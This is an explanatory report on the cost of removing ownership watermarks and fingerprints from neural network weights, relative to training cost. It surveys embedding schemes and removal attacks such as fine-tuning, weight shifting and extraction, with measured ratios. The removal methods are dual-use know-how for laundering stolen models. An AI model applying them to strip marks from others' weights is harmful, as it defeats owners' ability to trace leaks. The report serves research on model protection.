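# The Cost of Removing a Model Watermark Compared with the Cost of Training the Model, as Models Grow

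## Marks in model weights and what it means to remove one

A model watermark is a signal that the owner of a neural network puts into it in order to recognise it later. A network's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of them can run the network, alter it or pass it on. An owner who marks the weights hopes to prove ownership of a copy that turns up elsewhere, or to find out who leaked it. Whoever holds the copy may want to remove the mark. The mark's value therefore depends on the cost of removing it, and the obvious comparison is with the cost of training the model from scratch.

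In one such leak, in January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, then confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an old Mistral model and described the copy as "quantised (and watermarked)", according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Owners who publish their weights have a related worry about whether others follow the licence. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the team behind a model called Llama3-V built it in 2024 on someone else's open model without saying so, and withdrew it once outsiders noticed.

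### How people make and change weights

Training a language model begins with pre-training. The model processes an enormous amount of broad text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model predicts each next token a little better. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a comparatively small dataset, for instance to make it follow instructions. Continued pre-training trains it further on broad text like that used in pre-training. These kinds of training have no sharp boundary between them. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) points out that a developer who trains a model in three stages can choose which of them to call pre-training. Someone trying to remove a mark can likewise do any amount of training, from a few minutes of fine-tuning to almost training the model again.

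LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices that act as a correction to them. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero. Quantization stores each weight less precisely, often in 8 or 4 bits, so the model fits on smaller hardware. Merging combines the weights of several related models into one.

A mark can disappear through ordinary changes to a model, without anyone meaning to remove it. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature and the popular models on Hugging Face and found that people mainly modify open models through quantization, pruning, merging and fine-tuning.

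### Three kinds of mark

The oldest approach encodes a message in the parameters (another word for weights). Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, hid 256 bits in one layer of a small image classifier. They averaged the layer's filters to get a list of 576 numbers, *w*, and generated a secret matrix *X* of random numbers with one row per bit. To read bit *j*, the owner multiplies each number in *w* by the matching entry in row *j* of *X* and adds up the results:

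*b<sub>j</sub>* = 1 if Σ<sub>i</sub> *X<sub>ji</sub>* *w<sub>i</sub>* ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

Uchida and colleagues wrote the message by adding a penalty to the training objective that shrinks as the bits read from the weights get closer to the message. The network has far more weights than it needs, so it can hold the message and still learn the task. The marked classifier got 7.97% of test images wrong, against 8.04% for an unmarked one. An owner can also fine-tune a different message into each customer's copy and use it to trace a leaked copy to the customer. But the owner can't read a message without the suspect's weights, so the method doesn't help if the suspect only offers the model as an online service.

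A trigger mark avoids that problem, because the owner only has to send the model some inputs. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, trained image classifiers to attach preset wrong labels to a secret set of images. A network that reproduces those labels almost certainly descends from the owner's. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to text. Its standard set-up has ten secret prompts, each a jumble of characters from classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random vocabulary items, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The marked model answers all ten with "ハリネズミ", the Japanese for hedgehog. Planting the mark takes at most 60 training examples and, for a model with 13 billion weights, under a minute on one graphics processor (GPU). To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the prompts and measures the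 trigger success rate, which is the share of prompts that still produce the preset answer.

A text watermark in the weights works on everything the model writes, without a secret prompt. It grew out of watermarks that software adds while a model is generating text. In one well-known scheme, the software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list". It then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens before the model picks the next one. Only someone with the key can count the green tokens in a passage. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step, 200 tokens of text without the watermark should include about 50 green ones, give or take about six, and would be very unlikely to include 90 by chance.

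Some watermarks are added during sampling, the step in which software picks each token from the model's probabilities. Because such a watermark is in the sampling software, a person who has the weights can avoid it by using other software. Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, note that rewriting the sampling code gives back the original model with no loss of quality. Removing the watermark therefore costs anyone who holds the weights almost nothing.

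Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, moved the green-list habit into the weights. They took Llama 2 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, and trained a copy of it to match the word probabilities that the original has with the watermarking software switched on. By their settings this took about 164 million tokens. Afterwards the copy favoured green tokens under ordinary sampling. More recent schemes skip the training. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, add a calculated offset to the model's last layer only, and report a detection rate of at least 99% with false alarms on 1% of unmarked text. (A detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate, since a test that flags everything catches every marked sample.)

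Papers in this field use "watermark" and "fingerprint" inconsistently. *Instructional Fingerprinting* uses "watermark" only for methods that show whether a model wrote some text, and calls its hedgehog prompts a "fingerprint" because they show whether one model came from another. In *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Lederer, Mayer and Rauber (2023) use "fingerprint" for a mark that differs from one recipient to the next. Xu and colleagues use the word more broadly, for both planted marks and features that a model has without any planting. In papers on language models, "fingerprint" very often means a trigger mark.

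### When a mark counts as removed

The definitions of removal that researchers have settled on all require that the owner's test no longer detects the mark and that the model stays about as useful as before. The
second condition matters because it is easy to destroy a mark by destroying the model. Adi and colleagues therefore exclude as trivial an attacker who hands in an unmarked network with very low accuracy. Removal also means changing the model itself. An operator who leaves the weights alone and filters out suspicious prompts has blocked the owner's check, which Lederer and colleagues list separately as invalidation.

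Both conditions depend on a number that someone has to choose. For the owner's test, the most careful treatment is probably *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), which compared eleven watermarking schemes for image classifiers. Most of the papers behind these schemes did not specify how strong a surviving mark had to be, so Lukas and colleagues generated 100 random keys, tried them on 20 to 30 unmarked networks, and set each scheme's threshold so that an unmarked network would pass about one time in twenty.

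The threshold for counting a mark as surviving varies greatly by scheme. For the message that Uchida and colleagues encode in the parameters, it was about 58% of the bits, not far above the 50% expected by chance. For the trigger images of Adi and colleagues, on a classifier with 1,000 possible labels, it was 0.66%. With a key of 100 images, the mark would therefore count as surviving if the model gave just one image its preset label.

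One false alarm in twenty is also quite lenient for an accusation of theft. If the owner wants only one false alarm in a million, and unmarked networks match a 100-bit message like coin tosses, the threshold rises from 58 matching bits to about 74. An attacker who reduces the match to 70 bits has then removed the mark by the strict standard but not by the lenient one, with the same model and the same amount of computation. The stricter test protects innocent people better, but it also lets an attacker remove the mark with less computation.

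Papers also differ on how much performance a model can lose and still count as useful. Lukas and colleagues allow it to lose at most five percentage points of accuracy when the mark is removed. *MEraser* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on erasing trigger marks from language models, requires it to keep more than 90% of its original performance. For an image classifier that starts at 75.5% accuracy, the minimum would be 70.5% under the first rule and about 68% under the second. That difference is small, but language models have no single accuracy figure to compare. Researchers test them on a few benchmarks and on how well they predict ordinary text, so damage to an untested skill will not show up. Any claim that a language model stayed useful after removal therefore depends on what was tested.

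Any statement that removal is expensive covers only the methods somebody has tried. Christ and colleagues mark a model by adding random offsets to its last layer, and they prove that an attacker with limited knowledge of good text cannot remove the mark without spoiling the model. In their experiments, the strongest attack had to push text quality down to 0 out of 100 before the detection rate fell to 50%, which is still far from removal. Gloaguen and colleagues reply that prominent open models have no such offsets in their last layer. The owner has to add a component to hold them, and an attacker can simply disable it. That seems right, and it lowers the cost of removal from prohibitive to about zero. Measured removal costs are best read as upper limits, because a cleverer method may bring them down.

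### Why training cost is the yardstick

Training another model always escapes the mark. Adi and colleagues name this as the other trivial case that a definition has to exclude, and Christ and colleagues say that no watermark can be unremovable for someone who knows enough to train an unmarked model. Escaping a mark therefore never has to cost more than retraining.

For a mark to count as persistent, Adi and colleagues require that any procedure that strips it and leaves an accurate model could also have produced an accurate model in the same time from an arbitrary network. The attacker then gains nothing from having the stolen weights and might as well have trained from scratch, which is the best protection an owner can hope for.

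It also explains why anyone would remove a watermark. *REFIT* (2019), a study of watermark removal, assumes that the attacker has only a small dataset, reasoning that a person with enough data to train a good model has little cause to steal one and risk being caught. Lederer and colleagues add shortages of expertise, time and computing power as motives. An attacker with plenty of computing power but no good data still cannot retrain the model, so a comparison based on computing alone understates what the stolen weights are worth to that attacker. Still, computing is what researchers can measure and compare across models, so the comparison starts there.

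The cost ratio is the compute needed to remove the mark divided by the compute used to train the model. At a ratio of 1, the mark gives as much protection as it can, because a thief saves no compute by stealing the model. When the ratio is close to 0, the thief keeps nearly the whole value of the training and the mark gives little protection. People who work on the safety of open models use the same measure. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes methods for building safeguards into a model so deeply that removing them takes effort closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. It also cites the judgement of the International AI Safety Report 2026 that this approach is promising but has so far been hard to do robustly.

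Lukas and colleagues call a watermark removal attack "fast" if it takes less than 25% of the time needed to train an unmarked model from scratch, and "slow" if it takes more than 75%. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who wants to spend less than 10% of the original training cost. These thresholds are conventions, and they make more sense for small models than for large ones. The image classifier that Lukas and colleagues trained on ImageNet, a collection of over 1.2 million labelled pictures, took 100 hours on a single GPU, so a fast attack on it would take less than 25 hours on the same GPU, which almost anyone could afford.

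*Instructional Fingerprinting* reports that training LLaMA, a 2023 language model from Meta, took 2,048 GPUs running for 23 days, or about 1.1 million GPU-hours. If removing a watermark took ten per cent of that compute, it would still need some 113,000 GPU-hours, far more than a disgruntled employee with a copy of the weights could obtain. For removal to take one night on one GPU, the ratio of removal compute to training compute would have to be around one in 100,000.

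## Calculating removal cost as a share of training cost

### From operations to tokens

GPU-hours depend on the type of GPU and how busy the software keeps it, so researchers usually measure training in floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or one multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave a rule for counting these operations that researchers still use.

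To process one token, a language model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per weight, or about 2*N* for a model with *N* weights. In training, a backward pass then works out how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Together they come to about 6*N* operations per token, so for *D* training tokens:

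training operations ≈ 6*ND*

*D* counts each token every time the model trains on it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) follows the same convention.

The rule assumes a dense model, which uses every weight to process every token. It also leaves out some of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to those before it. The omitted part grows with the length of the passage. In a model that represents each token by 8,192 numbers, it would add about 2% to the total for passages of 2,048 tokens and double the total for passages of about 98,000.

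Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight by the same procedure. If removing a mark takes *R* tokens, it takes about 6*NR* operations, and

cost ratio = 6*NR* / 6*ND* = *R* / *D*

Model size cancels out of the ratio, so an estimate needs only the number of tokens used for removal and the number used for training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, lists two trillion training tokens for Llama 2 7B. If removing a watermark from it took 100 million tokens, the cost ratio would be 0.005%. Meta trained its largest LLaMA model on about 1.4 trillion tokens. Removal in one night on one GPU required a ratio of around one in 100,000, which for this model is 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words.

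### Adjusting for other methods

LoRA takes about two thirds as many operations per token as full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, derives this from a single *n* × *n* matrix of weights. Full fine-tuning goes through the matrix three times: to compute the output, to pass the error back to the previous layer, and to compute the change to each weight. Each pass takes *n*² multiply-and-add steps, so the total is 3*n*². LoRA freezes the matrix, which removes the last pass, and trains two thin matrices instead. These take 6*nr* steps, where *r* (the rank) is their narrow dimension, so the total is 2*n*² + 6*nr*. With *n* = 4,096, that is 67% of the steps in full fine-tuning at *r* = 16 and 79% at *r* = 256. LoRA on *R* tokens therefore takes about 4*NR* operations, for a cost ratio of 2*R*/(3*D*).

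LoRA cuts the arithmetic by a third, but it cuts an attacker's memory needs by more. According to Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it. However, LoRA learns less efficiently when a dataset exceeds the capacity of its small matrices, so a watermark that takes *R* tokens to remove by full fine-tuning may take more tokens with LoRA.

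A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks of weights and sends each token through only a few of them, so *N* has to be the number of active parameters, the weights that any one token passes through. The open Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has about 670 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the rule gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, close to the 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> that Epoch AI lists. With all the weights, it would give 18 times as many. Fine-tuning normally uses the same number of active parameters as pre-training, so *N* cancels here too and the cost ratio is again *R*/*D*.

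Some removal methods use a second model to write text or supply labels for training. If that model is the same size, its forward pass adds 2*N* operations per token. Removal then takes about 8*NR* operations, and the cost ratio is 4*R*/(3*D*).

Editing the weights directly uses no training tokens, so *R* is zero. Lukas and colleagues defeated one watermarking scheme for image classifiers by reordering the neurons within layers, which leaves the classifier's answers unchanged. Changing every weight once takes about *N* operations, which is less than a ten-trillionth of the training cost for a model trained on two trillion tokens. But many edits damage the model, and the attacker then has to fine-tune it to recover its quality. In that case, *R* is the number of tokens used for fine-tuning.

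### What happens as models grow

How the cost ratio changes with size depends on how many more tokens developers use to train larger models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) used over 400 trained language models to find the best use of a fixed amount of compute. It concluded that a developer who doubles the number of weights should also double the number of training tokens, and that the best balance is about 20 tokens per weight. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) redid the analysis with three different counts of the models' weights, and the best balance stayed near 20 tokens per weight each time.

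Suppose, then, that *D* = 20*N*, and that the removal tokens grow as some power of model size, *R* = *cN*<sup>a</sup>, where *c* is a constant. If *a* is 0, every model needs the same number of removal tokens. If *a* is 1, a model ten times larger needs ten times as many, and if *a* is 0.5 it needs about 3.2 times as many. The cost ratio becomes:

*R* / *D* = *cN*<sup>a</sup> / 20*N* = (*c* / 20) *N*<sup>a − 1</sup>

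When *a* is below 1, the ratio falls as models grow. The table shows how quickly it falls, assuming that removing the watermark from a model with one billion weights takes 20 million tokens.

| Weights | Training tokens | Cost ratio, *a* = 0 | Cost ratio, *a* = 0.5 | Cost ratio, *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.01% | 0.032% | 0.1% |
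| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 billion | 20 trillion | 0.0001% | 0.0032% | 0.1% |

The figure of 20 million tokens is only an example. A different starting figure would multiply every percentage by the same factor and leave the rate of decline unchanged.

Training compute, *C*, grows as *N*² because *N* and *D* grow in proportion, so the cost ratio varies as *C*<sup>(a − 1)/2</sup>. If the number of removal tokens is constant (*a* = 0), the ratio falls as one over the square root of *C*, and a hundredfold increase in compute cuts it to a tenth. If *a* is 0.5, the same increase cuts it to about a third.

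The threshold of 1 depends on *D* growing in proportion to *N*. If *D* instead grows as *N*<sup>b</sup>, the ratio varies as *N*<sup>a − b</sup> and falls only when *a* is below *b*. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more text, which implies a *b* of about 0.37. With that *b*, the ratio would rise with model size at *a* = 0.5. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate *b* and got values between 1.0 and 1.2. They attribute part of the disagreement to Kaplan's team having used the same number of training tokens for every model. A *b* of 1 therefore seems reasonable.

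The value of *a* has to be measured in removal experiments. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need fewer examples to reach a given level of performance, which hints that *a* could be small or even negative. But their finding is about learning to predict text, and it may not apply to removing a watermark.

### Training a model of the same size for longer

Many developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per weight, because a small model trained for a long time is cheaper to run than a larger one of similar quality. For a model of fixed size, *D* grows in proportion to training compute. If *R* stays constant, the cost ratio falls as 1/*C*, so ten times the compute cuts it to a tenth. If the developer instead split the extra compute between more weights and more tokens, the ratio would fall only to about a third.

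Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 70B, which is the same size, on 15 trillion. At the same *R*, the newer model's cost ratio is therefore 7.5 times smaller. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training tokens per active parameter in open models grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022, and by August 2025 recent models had about 20 times the ratio that Hoffmann's team recommended. For such models, every percentage in the table would be about 20 times smaller at the same *R*. A constant *R* is also an assumption here, because longer training might change how easily a model loses a watermark.

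Comparisons within one family of models can hide the effect of scale. Meta trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B on the same 2 trillion tokens. If removing a watermark took the same number of tokens for both models, their cost ratios would be the same, even though *a* would be 0. If the larger model needed somewhat more tokens, its ratio would be higher. Neither result would show that the ratio holds steady or rises when developers also train their larger models on more text.

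### What to count as training

The training run that produces the final model is only part of what a developer spends on computing. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. Their estimates for two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, are 12.3% and 22.6%. Dividing the removal cost by spending on all research computing, instead of the final run alone, would make the ratio roughly four to ten times smaller. But experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the difference is probably smaller when cost is measured in operations instead of money.

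The cost of the final training run is the better denominator for judging what a thief saves, because someone who trains a replacement does not have to repeat the owner's failed experiments. Denain and Wu note that a competitor who learns what works might reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. The larger total, which includes those experiments, is more relevant to an owner assessing how much investment a leak puts at risk.

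Regulators have also had to decide which compute counts as training, because the EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models exceed certain amounts of training compute. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers count pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If they generate 100 samples and train on the best ten, they count the compute for all 100. They can leave out failed experiments, exploratory research and evaluations of the model. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. That would be very precise for a cost ratio, because different choices of numerator and denominator can easily change the result tenfold.

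Reinforcement learning complicates the count. In this kind of training, the model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Writing a token takes about 2*N* operations and training on it takes another 6*N*, so each costs as much as 4/3 of a pre-training token. If the model writes and trains on *T* tokens in this way, the cost ratio is:

*R* / (*D* + 4*T*/3)

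Every token that the model writes but does not train on adds another third of a token to the denominator. Including reinforcement learning can have a negligible effect on the cost ratio. Thinking Machines counts 5.3 million answers in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. If those answers averaged 10,000 tokens, including them would lower the ratio by less than half a per cent of its value. With 15 trillion pre-training tokens and 5 trillion from reinforcement learning, the ratio would fall by 31%. An attacker who wants the finished model would have to reproduce both kinds of training, so the denominator should include both. For a watermark in a model that has only been pre-trained, the denominator should be *D* alone.

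### What to count as removal

A published removal cost often covers a single run with settings that worked. Lukas and colleagues, for example, tried many settings for each attack and assumed that the attacker would pick the best one knowing the results. Real attackers don't have the owner's key, so they can't run the owner's test to check whether the mark is gone. They may have to try several methods or keep training well after the mark disappears.

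A search that takes ten runs of equal length costs ten times as much as a single run. If one run costs 0.005% of training, the total is still only 0.05%, but if one run costs 10%, the total equals the cost of retraining. The first attacker bears most of the search cost, since others can reuse a method once it is published. It therefore makes sense to report the costs of the single run and the full search separately.

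The numerator should include the work of repairing lost quality, because a watermark only counts as removed if the model stays about as useful. Lukas's team tested an attack that first pushes the weights far from their starting values, which lowers accuracy, and then fine-tunes the network to recover it. For a language model, the tokens from both stages would count towards *R*.

When the repair is incomplete, the stripped model is worth less than the original, so comparing the cost of removal with the full cost of training understates the relative cost of removal. A fairer comparison is with the cost of training an unmarked model that is only as good as the damaged one. If that would take half the original tokens, the cost ratio is *R* / (*D*/2), twice the usual figure.

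### Comparing figures from different papers

Many papers report training in epochs, but an epoch is one pass through the dataset used, so the same number of epochs can mean very different amounts of training. Three epochs over ten million tokens is 30 million tokens, whereas a fraction of one epoch over a large pre-training collection can be trillions. In image experiments, Lukas and colleagues gave attackers who modify a network a third of the training images, so 30 epochs of fine-tuning on that share would process as many images as ten epochs on the full set.

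When a paper reports training steps, the total number of tokens is the steps multiplied by the tokens in each step. Kaplan and colleagues trained most of their models for 250,000 steps, each with 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, for a total of 131 billion tokens. Their dataset contained only 23 billion tokens, so the models went through it nearly six times. *D* for those runs is the full 131 billion, because it includes repeated tokens.

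GPU-hours are safe to compare only when both figures come from similar hardware running at similar efficiency. Lukas's team timed everything on one type of GPU, so their ratios are sound in this respect. Language model papers rarely allow such a direct comparison. In their cost estimates, Denain and Wu assume that pre-training achieves between 15% and 35% of the peak speed of an H800, a recent Nvidia GPU. The same calculation on the same chip takes 2.3 times as long at 15% as at 35%. Switching to less precise 8-bit arithmetic raises the chip's peak speed, which also changes the GPU-hours.

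Removal can take more compute as models grow, even while its share of training compute falls. Each removal token takes about 6*N* operations, so the total grows as *N*<sup>1 + a</sup>. Even if *a* is 0, removing a mark from a model ten times larger takes ten times as much compute.

If an H800 runs at 25% of its peak speed and costs $2 per hour, both figures within the ranges that Denain and Wu use, removal from the one-billion-weight model in the table costs about 27 cents. For the model with 1,000 billion weights, removal costs about $270 if *a* is 0, about $8,500 if *a* is 0.5 and about $270,000 if *a* is 1. Training that model costs about $270 million. At *a* = 0, removal therefore costs a thousand times as much for the larger model as for the smaller one, but its share of the training cost is a thousandth as large. The attacker also needs enough GPUs to hold the model. At 16 bits per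 weight, 1,000 billion weights fill the memory of 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, and fine-tuning needs more memory.

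## Measured ratios in image classifiers

Researchers first measured removal on image classifiers, which are cheap enough for one team to train, mark and attack many times over. These are small networks. The ones that Uchida, Adi and Lukas and their colleagues marked have between about one million and 40 million weights, against seven billion in Llama 2 7B. Their cost ratios count images instead of tokens. If training makes *E* passes (epochs) over the training set, and removal makes *e* passes over a share *s* of that set, then for the same network

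cost ratio = *s* × *e* / *E*

### Marks that seemed to survive

Uchida and colleagues trained their watermarked classifier for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They then fine-tuned it without the penalty that embeds the watermark, and all 256 bits stayed readable. The watermark also survived when they trained the network on a different set of images and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Setting 65% of the watermarked layer's weights to zero flipped no bits, and setting 80% to zero flipped two. They don't say how long they fine-tuned, but *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) gives the length as 20 epochs, which would be a cost ratio of 10%.

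Overwriting the first message with a second did more damage, flipping about 31% of the original bits in the marked layer but only 0.4% in a later layer with four times as much room. The more damaged message still matched on 69% of its bits, above the 58% threshold for survival that Lukas and colleagues later set.

Adi and colleagues tested their trigger images against a much stronger attacker, who could fine-tune with as many examples and epochs as the original training used. On CIFAR-10 that meant 60 epochs over the full set, for a cost ratio of 1. (*REFIT* reports 20 epochs of fine-tuning, which would make the ratio one third.) They fine-tuned either the last layer or every layer, sometimes after resetting the last layer to random values. If the owner had trained the mark in from the start, the network still gave nearly all the preset labels. Marks added to a finished network survived less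 well, and some largely disappeared when the attacker reset the last layer and retrained every layer.

The watermark also survived fine-tuning in an ImageNet network. After more fine-tuning on ImageNet, the network still gave every trigger image its preset label. After fine-tuning for CIFAR-10 instead, it did so for 24% of them, compared with none for an unmarked network.

These results suggest that removing a watermark takes at least as much compute as retraining the model, but they cover only one way of fine-tuning. Adi and colleagues used the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) from the end of the original training, which for CIFAR-10 was 0.001, a hundredth of the starting rate.

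### Larger steps and less data

*REFIT* showed how much watermark removal depends on the learning rate. It rebuilt the marked networks and fine-tuned them at a rate that started at 0.00001 and doubled every 20 epochs. Rates around 0.001 barely affected the watermark. The network began to change noticeably at about 0.005, and the watermark disappeared only at higher rates. The proposed explanation is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose what it learned earlier when later training leaves it out. Small steps had not moved the weights far enough for this to happen. A starting rate of about 0.05 usually removed the watermark within 20 epochs.

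Both the compute needed for removal and the accuracy left afterward depended on how many images the attacker had. A CIFAR-10 classifier watermarked with the trigger images from Adi's team began at 93.6% accuracy. Removal with 80% of the training images left it at 93.9%, and removal with 20% left it at 91.2%. On CIFAR-100, removal with 20% of the images lowered accuracy from 73.4% to 68.6%. Training from scratch on the same 20% reached only 87.4% on CIFAR-10 and 56.7% on CIFAR-100, so an attacker with that few images still did better by starting from the stolen weights. If the original training took 60 epochs, as it did for Adi and colleagues, then 20 epochs over 80% of the images is 27% of the training compute, and 20 epochs over 20% of them is 6.7%.

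*REFIT* also tested two ways to recover the lost accuracy. One slows changes to the weights that matter most for ordinary images. The other adds unlabelled pictures from elsewhere and uses the watermarked network to label them. This second method raised the 20% results to 92.4% on CIFAR-10 and 71.0% on CIFAR-100. It used 50 extra pictures for every 100 labelled ones, which raises the ratio from 6.7% to 10% before counting the labelling. An attacker with little data can therefore partly compensate with more computation, so a small dataset doesn't guarantee a small ratio.

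The same year, Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, removed trigger marks without a high learning rate. They first trained the network with a strong penalty on large weights, which erased the mark along with some accuracy. Then they fine-tuned it gently to repair the damage. The owner and the attacker each had half the training images, and the attacker's only labels came from the marked network. They timed each stage, so the ratios for CIFAR-10 can be calculated directly:

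| Trigger | Original training | Quick removal | Longer removal with better accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text added to photographs | 166 minutes | 20 minutes (12%) | 150 minutes (90%) |
| Noise added to photographs | 178 minutes | 20 minutes (11%) | 123 minutes (69%) |
| Unrelated abstract images | 112 minutes | 33 minutes (29%) | 190 minutes (170%) |

The quick removal lowered accuracy by up to 3.7 points. Getting to within about one point of the watermarked network's accuracy took roughly six to seven times as long, and for the abstract images it took longer than the original training. Most of the time therefore went into restoring accuracy. These times somewhat understate how long an attacker would need, because the software monitored the watermark to decide when to stop.

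### Eleven schemes and three families of attack

These papers each tested a few marks against a few attacks, while Lukas and colleagues ran a common set of attacks against all eleven of their schemes. Seven of the schemes are trigger marks, some using unrelated or altered pictures and others using pictures chosen to be near the network's boundary between two classes. Three write a message into the weights or into the signals between layers. The last, DAWN, changes a small share of an online service's answers without changing the weights.

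The attacks were of three types. Input preprocessing blurs, compresses or otherwise alters each image before the network classifies it. Model modification changes the stolen weights, for example by fine-tuning or pruning. These attackers had a third of the training images. Model extraction trains a separate network to copy the watermarked network's outputs. Extraction needs more data, so these attackers had all the training images, but without the true labels.

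No scheme survived every attack. On CIFAR-10, the best attack on each scheme lowered accuracy by less than one point. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by three points for one scheme and by at most two for the others. Preprocessing often weakened a watermark without removing it. Modification removed every watermark except one on ImageNet, but the method that worked varied by watermark.

The most widely effective attack was a form of extraction called transfer learning. The attacker starts with a network that Google had trained on other photographs and trains it for five epochs on the marked network's answers. On CIFAR-10 this removed every mark that had been in the weights. On ImageNet it failed to remove two trigger marks, and no other single attack removed all the marks either. Combining transfer learning with label smoothing, which trains the network to be less certain of its answers, removed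 all eleven marks on both datasets.

Transfer learning on ImageNet took 23 hours, just under the 25% of training time that Lukas and colleagues set as the limit for a fast attack. At their quoted GPU price of 43 cents an hour, it cost about $10, compared with $43 for training from scratch. The $10 excludes what Google spent on the starting network, which the attacker can download for free. Transfer learning also replaces the stolen weights with different ones, so it is closer to training a cheap substitute than to removing the watermark from a stolen copy.

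Watermarks that store a message in the model's parameters were the quickest to remove on ImageNet. Uchida and colleagues' watermark survived every modification except weight shifting, an attack designed to remove it. The owner reads the message from the average of a layer's filters. Weight shifting subtracts 1.3 times that average from every filter, so the new average is −0.3 times the old one and every bit flips. Five epochs of fine-tuning then repair the model's accuracy. Lukas and colleagues counted only matching bits, but a message with every bit wrong is as unlikely by chance as one with every bit right, so an owner who checked for both might still have some evidence.

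### Why the ratio stayed flat

Lukas and colleagues found that attacks took a similar fraction of training time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although training on one P100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia, took 100 times as long for ImageNet. If removal had taken a fixed amount of work, the ratio of removal time to training time on ImageNet would have been a hundredth of that on CIFAR-10.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
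|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | 1.28 million |
| Weights in the marked network | about 36 million | about 26 million |
| Training time | 1 hour | 100 hours |
| Transfer learning, share of training time | about 40% | about 25% |
| Slowest marking by the owner, share of training time | about 20% | about 1.6% |

Most of this follows from the formula at the start of this section, in which the size of the dataset cancels out. An attack that makes a set number of passes over a set share of the images therefore has the same ratio however large the dataset is. Weight shifting, for instance, used ten epochs over a third of the images on CIFAR-10 and five epochs over a third on ImageNet. Adi and colleagues trained for 60 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 30 on ImageNet. Against those schedules, weight shifting has a cost ratio of 5.6% on both datasets.

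The ratio is therefore flat largely because of how the experimenters set the length of the attacks. They did not look for the smallest number of images that would remove each mark. A third of CIFAR-10 is about 17,000 images. If that many had been enough on ImageNet, with the same number of epochs, the attack would have processed one twenty-sixth as many images as it did with a third of ImageNet.

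Some evidence suggests that so few images would not have been enough, at least for extraction. Transfer learning needed about 5,000 images on CIFAR-10, or 10% of the set, and at least 500,000 on ImageNet, or 39%. But those attackers had to train another network to do the whole task, while someone who modifies the stolen weights starts with a network that already performs it and may need far fewer images.

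The time the owner needed to embed a watermark grew much less than training time. The slowest scheme took about 12 minutes on CIFAR-10 and a little over an hour and a half on ImageNet, an eightfold increase, while training time rose a hundredfold. Most of the trigger schemes only have to teach the network a small set of pictures, and Lukas and colleagues generally stopped when it had learned them, so embedding time depends more on the watermark than on the training set. If making the network forget a watermark works the same way, removal time should also become a smaller share of training time as training grows, but this experiment can't show that because its attacks grew with the dataset.

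The comparison also gives no estimate of *a*, the rate in the scaling formulas at which removal tokens grow with the number of weights, because it tests longer training at roughly constant network size. The ImageNet classifier had fewer weights than the CIFAR-10 one, and it took longer to train because it used more data.

### Removal with almost no training data

Later work made removal less dependent on the size of the training set. In *Neural Dehydration*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) removed ten kinds of trigger mark from image classifiers using less than 2% of the training data, which is under 1,000 images for a set the size of CIFAR-10. They needed no data at all for five of the ten.

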